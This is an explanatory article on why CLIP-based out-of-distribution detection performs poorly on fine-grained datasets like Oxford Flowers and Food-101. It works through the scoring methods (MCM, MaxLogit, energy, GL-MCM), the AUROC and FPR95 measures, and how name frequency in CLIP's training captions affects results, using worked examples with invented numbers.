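# Why CLIP-based out-of-distribution detection struggles on fine-grained datasets such as Food-101 and Oxford Flowers

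## Known classes, unknown images and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an image belongs to none of the classes that a classifier covers. For example, a flower classifier that covers 51 species might receive photographs of a car, a fern and a common garden flower that is not one of the 51. An ordinary classifier always returns the best match among its 51 names, so it would label the car as a flower such as a poppy or an iris. An OOD detector first decides whether the image shows any of the 51 species, and lets the classifier name it only if it does. The research literature calls the classes that the classifier covers in-distribution (ID) and everything else OOD. In plainer terms, these are known classes and unknown classes.

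Much recent work uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches images with text. With CLIP, a developer can build the detector from the 51 names alone, without any training photographs. This detector has little trouble identifying the car as unknown, but the 52nd flower is harder. How much harder it is to detect an unknown class similar to the known ones depends on whether the classes are flowers, dishes, birds or car models.

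*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines an image as unknown, or OOD, for a model like CLIP if it belongs to none of the class names that the user supplies, whatever CLIP's training data contained. Older work called an image OOD if it came from a different distribution than the classifier's own training images. The survey uses the class list instead because CLIP's training images came from all over the web and very probably included the 52nd flower. If the user deletes "foxglove" from the list, every foxglove photograph becomes unknown. A blurred or badly lit picture of a listed species is still known, because the definition depends only on what the image shows.

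*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) treats far, near and fine-grained novelty as separate tasks, which differ in difficulty. In far novelty, the unknown classes are distant in meaning from the known ones, as the car is from the flowers. In near novelty, they are related but different kinds of thing. The paper's example is a zebra shown to a classifier that covers horses, and the fern shown to the flower identifier is a similar case. In fine-grained novelty, the known and unknown classes belong to the same narrow category, such as birds or, in the case of the 52nd flower, flowers.

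Papers differ on what counts as near or far novelty. Cao and colleagues use ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 general categories, as the known set and count iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, as far novelty. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, describe studies that class iNaturalist as near novelty against the same known set. The fine-grained case is also called open-set recognition, an older and looser term. As Miyai and colleagues explain, it typically meant splitting the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, whether the dataset held near-identical species, handwritten digits or everyday objects. They consider open-set recognition to have since merged into "hard OOD detection", which also includes tests of the horse-and-zebra kind. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking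 which classes each treated as known and unknown, because the name of a test gives little information about this.

### How CLIP matches images to names

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP as a pair of encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Newer models of this type exist, but *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP was still the most widely used in published work. CLIP comes in several sizes. Cao and colleagues run most of their experiments with ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version whose image encoder is a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a grid of small patches.

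Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. To cover many visual concepts, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

CLIP's training is contrastive, meaning that it learns by telling matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones. Each step uses a batch of 32,768 matching pairs. The encoders produce a vector for every image and every text in the batch, and the training program computes the cosine similarity between each image vector and each text vector. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Of the roughly one billion possible pairings in the batch, only 32,768 are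 matches. The program adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the matching pairs and lower that of all the others. This training uses no fixed list of categories. Each batch works like a classification test with 32,768 classes, one example of each, and a caption in place of each class name.

A user can turn the finished model into a classifier without further training:

1. Write a class prompt for each class, a sentence such as "a photo of a sweet pea, a type of flower".
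2. Run the prompts through the text encoder once and store the vectors, which for the flower identifier number 51.
3. Run the new image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image vector and each stored text vector, and pick the class with the highest.

Putting the class name in a sentence helps because captions on the web are seldom a single word and a bare name can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues give the example of "boxer", which is a dog breed in a pet dataset but could also mean an athlete. They found that naming the category in the prompt helped on several fine-grained datasets, including one of food.

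If probabilities are wanted, a softmax converts the similarities into positive numbers that add up to one. With $v$ for the image vector, $t_k$ for the text vector of class $k$, and $K$ classes in all, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a small number that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The sum in the denominator runs over the known classes only. There is no entry for "none of these", and a photograph of a car still gets 51 flower probabilities that add up to one.

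Detection therefore needs a separate score $S(x)$ for each image $x$, which should be high for known images and low for unknown ones. Simple detectors compute it from the same 51 similarities, for example as the largest softmax probability (maximum concept matching, or MCM) or as the largest raw similarity (MaxLogit). If the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the detector accepts the image as known; otherwise it rejects it. Computing the score requires no photographs of the known classes, since the text vectors come from names. However, Cao and colleagues set the threshold so that a high share of known images, typically 95%, score above it, which in practice requires at least a sample of known images.

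The method assumes that an image of an unlisted class will match every listed name less well than an image of a listed class matches its own name. This assumption is safe for the car, since no sentence about a flower describes it, but much less safe for the 52nd flower, because "A photo of a mallow, a type of flower" describes many other flowers fairly well.

### The datasets

Testing the hard case requires unknown images from the same narrow category as the known ones, and a held-out-class test is the usual way to get them. Cao and colleagues pick half of a dataset's classes at random as known and treat the rest as unknown. With 102 kinds of flower, this gives the 51 species of the example and 51 to reject. Because both halves come from one collection, the detector gets little help from backgrounds, cameras or image quality and has to rely on the subject of the picture.

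Food-101 contains 101,000 photographs, 1,000 for each of 101 dishes. Bossard, Guillaumin and Van Gool (2014), in *Food-101*, split each class into 750 training images and 250 test images. The photographs came from foodspotting.com, where people posted pictures of what they were eating and recorded the type of food. Bossard and colleagues chose the 101 most popular and consistently named dishes, so many ordinary people had already attached the class names to photographs. They cleaned the test images by hand but deliberately left the training images uncleaned, arguing that a practical vision system should cope with such data. The noise is mostly intense colours and sometimes wrong labels. It matters only for methods that learn from the training images, since a detector built only from class names does not use them.

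The same dish can look quite different from one photo to the next, because cooks prepare it differently and the ingredients of some dishes, such as a mixed salad, have no fixed arrangement. Bossard and colleagues note, though, that people can usually identify a dish from one picture by the colours and textures of its parts. Some pairs of Food-101 classes, such as paella and risotto, are similar, but many, such as edamame and macarons, are not.

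Oxford Flowers is smaller than Food-101, and its class sizes vary more. Nilsback and Zisserman (2008), in *Automated flower classification over a large number of classes*, collected 8,189 images of flowers common in the United Kingdom, with between 40 and 250 images per class. They got most of the images from the web and took a few themselves. Three experts helped with the labels. The paper lists 103 classes, but TensorFlow's entry for the dataset, which is usually called Oxford Flowers-102, has 102. The paper's page of example flowers shows petunia twice, which probably explains the difference.

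The features that distinguish two flower species depend on the pair. Nilsback and Zisserman note that colour distinguishes a bluebell from a sunflower, shape distinguishes a daffodil from a dandelion, and petal patterns distinguish a pansy from a tiger lily. Colour doesn't help identify snapdragons, because they come in many colours. Their classifier was trained on images of every class but still misclassified a tree mallow as a pink primrose and a petunia as garden phlox.

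The flower names also cause difficulties. Radford and colleagues remark that the released dataset does not appear to include class names, only numbers, so anyone who wants to use it with CLIP has to get the names from elsewhere. The names in the original paper also vary in how specific they are. "Rose" covers a whole genus, while "bishop of llandaff" is a single variety of dahlia. "Mallow" and "tree mallow" are separate classes, and a random split can make the first known and the second unknown. The test then counts it as an error if a detector accepts a tree mallow as a mallow, although a gardener might not.

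Three other datasets serve as comparisons. CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, according to Caltech, which hosts it. Stanford Cars, from 2013, contains photographs of cars labelled by make, model and year. Oxford-IIIT Pets contains 7,349 images of 37 breeds, 25 of dogs and 12 of cats.

### Two measures of detection

Almost every paper on the subject reports two numbers, AUROC and FPR95. The invented scores below, for ten photographs sent to the flower identifier, show how both work. Five photographs show known species and five do not.

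| Photograph | On the list? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower | yes | 0.92 |
| Daffodil | yes | 0.85 |
| Tree mallow | no | 0.77 |
| Foxglove | yes | 0.71 |
| Snapdragon | yes | 0.64 |
| Garden phlox | no | 0.55 |
| English marigold | yes | 0.48 |
| Toad lily | no | 0.40 |
| Fern | no | 0.31 |
| Car | no | 0.12 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known image scores above a random unknown one. Five known and five unknown images make 25 pairs. The sunflower and the daffodil score above all five unknown images, which gives 10 correctly ordered pairs. The foxglove and the snapdragon each score below only the tree mallow, which adds 8. The English marigold scores above the toad lily, the fern and the car, which adds 3. The total is 21 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and one that scores images at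 random gets about 50%. The curve plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, so AUROC summarizes the ranking over every possible threshold without requiring a choice of one.

FPR95 uses a single threshold. It is the share of unknown images that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of known images. Lower is better, and random scores would give about 95%. With only five known images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to drop to 0.48, the marigold's score. That threshold also accepts two of the five unknown images, the tree mallow and the garden phlox, so FPR95 is 40%.

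Both figures depend heavily on which unknown images are in the test, even when the detector and its scores stay the same. If the car and the fern are the only unknown images in the table, AUROC is 100% and FPR95 is zero. If the three unlisted flowers are the only ones, AUROC falls to 73% (11 wins out of 15) and FPR95 rises to 67%. An average over mixed unknown images can be fairly good even when the detector mistakes most of the unlisted flowers for known classes.

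FPR95 is also more sensitive than AUROC to the worst-scoring known images. If the English marigold had scored 0.10, AUROC would drop from 84% to 72%, but FPR95 would jump from 40% to 100%, because the threshold would fall below the car's score. In a test with thousands of images, a single bad photograph cannot do this, because the threshold can leave out the lowest-scoring 5% of known images. But three species whose names match their photographs poorly can be enough to lower the threshold for all the others, since three of 51 equally sized species make up about 6% of the known images.

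Neither number measures whether accepted images then get the right label. A foxglove that is accepted as known but labelled "snapdragon" counts as a success in both, which is why Li and colleagues report classification accuracy on the known classes separately.

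## How class-name scores are computed and why they bunch together

The detector reduces the flower identifier's 51 similarities between a photograph and the class prompts, $s_k = \cos(v, t_k)$, to a single score and compares that score with its threshold $\lambda$. The similarities lie close together. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) observed in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* that CLIP's similarities between images and class prompts almost always fall between 0.1 and 0.3. A sunflower photograph might have a similarity of 0.30 with the sunflower prompt and 0.27 with the daisy prompt. Any sign that a flower is missing from the list must therefore appear in differences of a few hundredths.

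### MaxLogit, MCM and energy

The simplest score is the largest similarity itself:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}} = \max_k s_k$$

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed MaxLogit for ordinary image classifiers. A logit is the classifier's raw output for a class, before the softmax, and CLIP's similarities serve as its logits. The usual score at the time was the largest softmax probability, which the paper argues works poorly when many classes look alike. The softmax splits the probability among the look-alikes, so a familiar image can get a low top probability just because its exact class is hard to determine. Switching to MaxLogit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, but made almost no difference for one with ten clearly distinct classes.

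MCM, which Ming and colleagues introduced, brings the softmax back for CLIP:

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_k \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Ming and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 1 by default, whereas people normally use about 0.01 to classify images with CLIP. At 0.01, the model gives a confident answer even when the top class leads by only a few hundredths in similarity.

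The energy score uses only the denominator of the softmax. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define an energy that is low for familiar images. Its negative follows the convention that known images score high:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = \tau \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j/\tau)$$

Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of energy scores over softmax confidence with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten everyday categories. The classifier's softmax confidence was 1.0 for a picture from one of its classes and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. They attribute the gap to training, which pushes energy down for labelled images of the known classes. CLIP has had no such training on the user's 51 flower names, so this part of their argument doesn't apply to a detector built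 from names alone.

Liu and colleagues also derive an equation that connects the three scores. For any temperature it can be written as

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}} = S_{\text{energy}} + \tau \log S_{\text{MCM}}$$

MCM therefore subtracts the energy from the largest similarity. Liu and colleagues consider this a defect because, in an ordinary classifier, known images have both a higher top logit and a higher energy score, so the subtraction cancels useful information.

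### The argument for a softmax at temperature 1

Training an ordinary classifier raises the correct class's logit far above the rest, and softmax then exaggerates the classifier's confidence. Ming and colleagues argue that CLIP's contrastive training has the opposite effect. It spreads vectors out over a 512-dimensional space (for the ViT-B/16 version), where evenly spread points are all about equally far from one another. An unknown image should therefore be about equally similar to every class prompt, while a known image should have one similarity that stands out from the average. With a long list of classes, though, the highest similarity can be nearly the same for known and unknown images, so Ming and colleagues compare how far each image's best match stands out.

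They support this with a theorem about false acceptances. The theorem assumes that, for every unknown image, the second-largest similarity $s_{(2)}$ exceeds the average similarity of all $K-1$ classes other than the best match by less than some constant $\delta$. Such a constant always exists because cosine similarities are bounded, so the assumption is informative only if $\delta$ is small, meaning that no group of names scores well above the others.

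Under this assumption, the softmax detector accepts no more unknown images than a MaxLogit detector does, provided that the temperature is higher than

$$T = \frac{\lambda (K-1)(\lambda_{\text{raw}} + \delta - s_{(2)})}{K\lambda - 1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the threshold for MCM and $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ the threshold for MaxLogit. Ming and colleagues checked the condition with 100 general ImageNet classes as known and iNaturalist's plants as unknown. They read the values off their score charts: $\lambda_{\text{raw}} \approx 0.26$, $\delta \approx 0.03$, $s_{(2)} \approx 0.23$ and $\lambda \approx 0.011$. These give $T \approx 0.65$, and since 1 is above 0.65, they call the softmax at temperature 1 provably superior in this test.

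The check is less firm than that. With a denominator $K\lambda - 1$ of only 0.1, a small error in reading $\lambda$ changes $T$ a lot. If the true threshold were 0.0105, which also rounds to 0.011, $T$ would be about 1.25 and the condition would fail. The formula also uses a single value for $s_{(2)}$, although it differs from image to image.

For unlisted flowers, the bigger limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that MCM does no worse than MaxLogit. If MaxLogit accepts 90% of unlisted flowers as known, the theorem allows MCM to accept up to 90% as well. The argument from evenly spread vectors fits a car, which has no particular relation to any flower name, but not an unlisted flower such as a tree mallow, which is closer to "mallow" than to "sunflower".

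In Ming and colleagues' experiments, MCM's softmax improved detection on broad lists of everyday classes but made little difference on lists of dishes, pets or cars tested against unrelated images. They also found that any softmax temperature between 0.5 and 100 works about equally well.

### What MCM measures at temperature 1

Write $s_{\max}$ for the largest similarity and $\bar{s}$ for the mean of all $K$. Dividing the top and bottom of the MCM formula by $\exp(s_{\max}/\tau)$ gives

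$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} \exp\left(-(s_{\max}-s_j)/\tau\right)}$$

If the similarities lie in a band that is narrow compared with $\tau$, every exponent is close to zero, and $\exp(-x) \approx 1 - x$ holds for small $x$. The sum is then approximately $K - K(s_{\max}-\bar{s})/\tau$. Taking logarithms,

$$\log S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\tau} - \log K$$

At temperature 1, MCM therefore ranks images almost exactly by the largest similarity minus the mean similarity. The next term in the expansion subtracts half the variance of the similarities. If the similarities all lie between 0.1 and 0.3, their variance cannot exceed 0.01, so this correction is at most 0.005, and usually far smaller.

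Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, derived essentially the same result for ordinary classifiers: at high temperatures, the softmax score depends on how far the largest output lies above the average of the others. They had to raise the temperature into the hundreds because an ordinary classifier's logits span a wide range. CLIP's similarities span about 0.2, so a temperature of 1 is already high. Raising it to 10 divides the margin $s_{\max}-\bar{s}$ by ten for every image and leaves the ranking nearly unchanged, which explains why Ming and colleagues saw so little effect.

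The formula also shows why the scores bunch together. If all 51 similarities were equal, MCM would be 1/51, or 0.0196, its lowest possible value. If one were 0.3 and the other fifty 0.1, the most extreme case within the usual band, MCM would be 0.0238. Every photograph, whether of a listed flower, an unlisted flower or a car, scores between these two values. Detection suffers because known and unknown images overlap within this interval, not because the interval is small, since AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores.

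When all the class names are flowers, the mean causes much of that overlap. An image's similarity to "a photo of a mallow, a type of flower" comes partly from its being a mallow and partly from its being a photo of a flower. The second part is common to all 51 prompts, so it raises the maximum and the mean equally and cancels out of the margin between them. In an invented example, a sunflower image has a similarity of 0.32 with "sunflower" and 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16 with "bus", "hammer" and "spaniel", which gives a margin of 0.11. If the other three names are also flowers, with similarities of 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27, the margin shrinks to 0.03. An unlisted flower also has similar scores with all the prompts, so its margin is small too. The difference between the two margins depends on how much better the right name fits a known flower than the closest wrong name fits an unknown one.

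The common part of the similarities cancels exactly in MCM at every temperature, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves softmax probabilities unchanged. MaxLogit keeps the common part. This is very useful for detecting a car, whose similarity to every flower prompt is low, but it doesn't help tell one flower from another. It can also add noise. If a listed flower is small in the frame, all its similarities might be 0.04 lower, which would leave its MCM score unchanged but put its MaxLogit score below that of an unlisted flower in close-up.

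Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, found that the highest similarity to any class prompt is, on average, higher for known images than for unknown ones. The two groups' scores can still overlap, and when the classes are nearly identical, variation between photographs can easily exceed the difference in averages.

The energy score at temperature 1 also does little to help a flower identifier detect unlisted flowers. The same approximation gives $S_{\text{energy}} \approx \bar{s} + \log K$, so the score ranks images by their mean similarity to all the class names. This mean measures how much an image looks like a flower, so an unlisted flower can score as high as a listed one.

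### An example with four flower prompts

The following example uses invented similarities for a classifier with four known classes: mallow, pink primrose, petunia and sunflower. Tree mallow is not one of the known classes.

| Photograph | Similarities, in the order above | MaxLogit | Largest minus mean | MCM, temperature 1 | MCM, temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallow, clear (known) | 0.32, 0.29, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.0300 | 0.2576 | 0.93 |
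| Mallow resembling a pink primrose (known) | 0.31, 0.305, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.0188 | 0.2547 | 0.60 |
| Tree mallow (unknown) | 0.31, 0.29, 0.29, 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.0200 | 0.2550 | 0.78 |
| Car (unknown) | 0.16, 0.15, 0.15, 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.0100 | 0.2525 | 0.53 |

For the clear mallow, the approximation gives an MCM score of $e^{0.03}/4 = 0.2576$, which matches the exact value to four digits.

The car ranks last on every score. Its MaxLogit score is far below the flowers' because its similarities are about half theirs. MCM depends only on the differences between an image's similarities, so the car scores low because it matches no one name much better than the others. At temperature 1, its MCM score is only 0.0022 below that of the lowest-scoring known flower.

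The tree mallow scores higher than the confused mallow at both temperatures. A threshold low enough to accept both known flowers therefore also accepts the tree mallow. MaxLogit scores both mallows at 0.31, so it cannot separate them either.

Lowering the softmax temperature spreads the scores over a much wider range but doesn't correct their order, so a wrong ranking can look more decisive. The unknown flower still scores higher than the known one, but the gap grows from 0.2550 versus 0.2547 to 0.78 versus 0.60.

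At a temperature of 0.01, the energy score gets this example right, with 0.321 for the clear mallow, 0.315 for the confused one, 0.313 for the tree mallow and 0.166 for the car. A second close match raises the score, so the confused mallow gains from its resemblance to the primrose. But a tree mallow that resembled both listed flowers would gain in the same way. The result depends on the invented numbers, so it is no reason to expect the energy score to solve the problem.

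### False rejections and false acceptances

The detector can make two errors in this example. It can falsely reject a known image that matches sibling classes about equally well, because no single name stands out. Even if there is strong evidence that a flower is either a mallow or a pink primrose, both of which are on the list, the flower may get a low score. The detector can also falsely accept an unknown image that closely matches one of the siblings. The tree mallow matches "mallow" about as well as many mallows do, so it looks known.

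Temperature affects false rejections much more than false acceptances. At temperature 0.01, the score depends mainly on the nearest rival. A rival only 0.005 behind the best match gets about 38% of the two names' combined probability, however many other names are on the list. At temperature 1, each rival affects the score only through its share of the mean. That share is a quarter with four prompts, so the example exaggerates each rival's effect. If the list had 47 more flower names, each with a similarity of 0.27 to both images, the confused mallow and the tree mallow would be practically tied at temperature 1, with scores of 0.02037 and 0.02038. At temperature 0.01, they would still be clearly in the wrong order, with scores of 0.39 and 0.47.

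A test by Ming and colleagues is consistent with this. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, which include many similar animals, they scored images only by the difference between the two largest similarities. This score averaged an AUROC of 70.2% against four sets of unrelated images, compared with 90.8% for MCM at temperature 1. A detector that uses only this difference is likely to reject many known images because their class closely resembles another on the list.

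Liang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why high temperatures help ordinary classifiers. For a picture of a dog, their classifier's output was high for "dog", nearly as high for "cat", and much lower for "car" and "truck". Known images often have this uneven pattern, which lowers their softmax score at a low temperature but not at a high one.

Changing the temperature only reweights the same $K$ similarities, so it cannot prevent a false acceptance when an unknown image's similarities look just like those of a known one. Liang and colleagues split the 100 everyday categories of CIFAR-100 into 80 known and 20 unknown, and trained a classifier on the 80. Their method, which combines a high temperature with a small adjustment to each image's pixels, raised AUROC from 83.4% to 96.2% when the unknown images were crops from a different dataset, but only from 76.6% to 77.8% when they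 came from the 20 held-out categories. The method helped far less with unknown classes that resemble the known ones, although this test did not use CLIP or fine-grained categories.

The two errors are also linked through the threshold. If more than 5% of known images score low because they match several sibling classes, the FPR95 threshold drops and more unlisted flowers pass. Reducing false rejections by raising these scores can therefore lower FPR95 even if the scores of unknown images don't change. Lowering the unknown images' scores directly requires more information, such as negative labels, which give an unlisted flower another name to match.

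### Adding scores from image patches

All the scores so far depend on one vector for the whole photograph, which could blur the small features that distinguish two species, such as petal markings. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) add a score based on parts of the image in *GL-MCM*. They designed it for a different problem, photographs with several objects. For instance, most ImageNet pictures of a stretcher also show people, and the vector for the whole image mixes the two.

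CLIP's image encoder builds its final vector by taking a weighted average over regions of the picture and projecting the result into the space it shares with text. GL-MCM skips the averaging and projects each region separately. For ViT-B/16 this produces a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patch vectors $v_i$, each of which the detector can compare with the class prompts. The local score is the highest class probability found in any patch:

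$$S_{\text{local}} = \max_{i,k} \frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

The final score is $S_{\text{MCM}} + w\,S_{\text{local}}$. Miyai and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 0.5 for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the picture, and to 1 for datasets whose images show several objects.

With ImageNet-1K as the known set and four sets of unrelated images as unknown, the local score alone had an average AUROC of 73.7%, compared with 90.8% for MCM. It failed on objects that fill the frame, such as a jacamar (a tropical bird), because no single patch contains enough of the object. Adding the local score to MCM still raised AUROC to 91.5% and lowered FPR95 from 42.7% to 35.3%. The combined score also depended on the temperature, reaching only 84.7% AUROC when the local softmax used 0.01 instead of 1.

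Scoring patches could help with flowers because one patch might contain the spotted throat of a foxglove and little else. If CLIP associates that pattern with the word "foxglove", the patch could raise the score of a foxglove photo that looks ambiguous as a whole and keep it from being wrongly rejected. Miyai and colleagues did not test this, since none of their known sets is fine-grained.

The local score may not reduce false acceptances much. It takes the best result over 196 patches and all the known classes, so an unlisted flower has 196 chances to match one of them. A patch of plain pink petal fits several species, and the class prompt doesn't indicate which part of the flower matters. The softmax still covers only the known names, so whatever a patch has in common with all flowers cancels out, as it does for the whole image.

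GL-MCM is designed to accept an image that shows a known object next to an unknown one, which creates another difficulty with food photographs. If French fries are on the list and steak is not, a plate of steak with fries would tend to score as known. That would be correct for a search engine looking for fries, but it would be an error in a held-out-class test that labels the photograph "steak".

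## What CLIP knows about flower and dish names

MCM, MaxLogit and the energy score are all computed from the same similarities between a photograph and the class names. If CLIP matches a photograph of a listed flower poorly with that flower's name, none of these scores can correct the error.

Zero-shot accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct class has the highest similarity, gives a first idea of how well CLIP matches names to photographs. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured it in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* using OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on public data. The models in the table were trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. ViT-B/32 works like ViT-B/16 but divides each picture into larger patches. The "rare names" are the 20% of each dataset's classes whose names appear least often in LAION's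 captions.

| Dataset | ViT-B/16, all classes | ViT-B/32, all classes | ViT-B/32, common names | ViT-B/32, rare names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 89.3% | 86.7% | 87.4% | 83.5% |
| Food-101 | 86.2% | 80.9% | 80.4% | 82.5% |
| Stanford Cars | 83.6% | 79.2% | 81.1% | 72.9% |
| Oxford Flowers | 69.2% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 50.6% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 67.2% | 63.8% | 69.1% | 40.1% |

With ViT-B/16, flowers trail dishes by 17 points and birds trail them by 19. (The two flower groups average out to about 66%, slightly below the 68.0% for all classes, perhaps because the two calculations weight the classes differently.)

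These figures measure accuracy only on images from listed classes, so they do not measure detection. For example, a model could correctly name every 2011 Audi on its list and still accept an unlisted 2012 Audi, because the 2011 name fits the newer car almost perfectly. Low accuracy is more informative because it means that many photographs of known classes match another name at least as well as their own.

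### Captions that leave out the species

CLIP learns what a foxglove looks like only if captions say "foxglove". Many people who post a picture of a flower don't know the species or don't mention it. A caption such as "pink flowers in my garden" teaches the model to match the photograph with a description that fits hundreds of species.

The contrastive training does little to make up for this. If one image-caption pair in 1,000 showed a flower, a batch of 32,768 pairs would contain about 33 flower photographs. Recognising that a picture shows a flower would rule out 99.9% of the captions, so CLIP would need knowledge of species only to choose among the few that remain. If those captions contain the word "flower" but no species name, petal markings and leaf shapes hardly help to find the right one.

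There is little direct evidence on how often captions omit the species. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched the pictures and captions of several training collections separately for a long list of concepts, and counted the pairs in which the two searches found no concept in common. The share was 5.3% in LAION-400M and 36.5% in YFCC-15M, a collection from the photo site Flickr. Captions are clearly noisy, but this count misses the omission of species names, which matters for identifying flowers. A foxglove photograph captioned "flower" would probably count as a match, because "flower" fits both the picture and the caption.

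*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that models of this type do better with moderately specific names, such as "leopard", than with broader ones, such as "feline". Vague captions alone don't explain this, because they should make the broad names do best. It seems more likely that CLIP does best with the names people ordinarily use. People write "leopard" and "sunflower" far more often than "feline" or "great masterwort", one of the Oxford Flowers classes.

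The same habit of naming the subject in a caption helps CLIP learn the names of popular dishes in Food-101. Someone who photographs a bowl of ramen usually knows it is ramen because they ordered it, and menus and recipes put the same name next to similar pictures.

### Names with few training examples

Udandarao and colleagues wanted to know how accuracy depends on the number of training examples. They tested ten CLIP models on 17 classification datasets, including all five in the table above. A training pair counted as an example of a concept only if the caption contained the concept's words and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. With $n$ for the number of such pairs, average accuracy followed a log-linear trend:

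$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training collection. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore brings about as much improvement as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The formula describes averages over groups of concepts with similar frequencies, so a single flower can lie well off the line.

CLIP might do better on common concepts because its training data contain near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues examined a model trained on a collection of 200 million image-caption pairs after the 50 million most similar to the test sets had been removed. Accuracy fell substantially, but the model still did better on more common concepts. Models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions showed the same trend.

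More than two-thirds of the concepts in all the collections were extremely rare, which puts them at the low end of this trend. OpenAI's limit of 20,000 pairs per search query reduces the number of examples of common concepts but doesn't add any of rare ones. Parashar and colleagues looked at the query statistics of MetaCLIP, a later model trained on data collected in much the same way. The average query yielded about 1,200 pairs, and more than half of the queries yielded fewer than 50. On the log-linear trend, a concept with 50 examples is $2.6b$ below one with 20,000.

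Parashar and colleagues counted concepts differently, by asking ChatGPT for synonyms of each class name, searching the captions for all of them, and using a second language model to discard captions in which the words meant something else, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". This method misses flowers that appear in a picture but not in its caption, and nobody can fully check its accuracy because the training data have no true labels. Still, the gaps in the table are large, with accuracy 19 points lower for rare flowers than for common ones and 29 points lower for rare birds.

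The gap disappears for dishes, and CLIP even does 2 points better on those with rare names. "Rare" is relative to the dataset, and even the rarest of 101 popular dishes may appear in plenty of captions. A dish with a common name can also look more like other classes. Food-101 has separate classes for steak and filet mignon, so CLIP will mislabel some steaks however many captions mention steak.

A random half of the Oxford Flowers classes would contain about ten of the 20 or so rarest. If CLIP misnames half the photographs in those ten classes, close to a tenth of all known images get the wrong name. Those that score low will lower the FPR95 threshold.

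CLIP's accuracy also depends on which concepts appear together in a picture. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on generated pictures that combined an ImageNet object with an accessory. Accuracy had a 0.99 correlation with the concepts' pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they occur together in the training captions than chance would predict. Accuracy differed by 18% between unusual and usual combinations. The pictures were artificial, but a real sunflower on a car's dashboard may also match its name less well than one in a field, so the detector might reject a flower that is on its list.

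### Names with other meanings

Some flower names are poor labels for CLIP even when they are common on the web. "Bird of paradise" is both a flower and a family of birds, and "bishop of llandaff" is both a dahlia variety and a Welsh clergyman. Captions about the birds and the clergyman shift the text vectors for these names away from the flowers. Many gardeners would caption a "sword lily" as a gladiolus, its other name.

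Ambiguous names can also make rare flowers look common in a frequency count. Udandarao and colleagues split multi-word names into single words and looked for captions that contained all of them, in any order. A search for the flower "bird of paradise" would therefore match a caption about a bird in a holiday paradise, although the additional check on the picture should remove most such matches.

As a simple remedy, Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym in LAION's captions. One of their examples is the "thorn apple", a white trumpet-shaped flower whose more common name in the captions is "datura". Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator that uses a CLIP text encoder to process prompts, produced an apple with thorns when given "thorn apple" and the right flower when given "datura".

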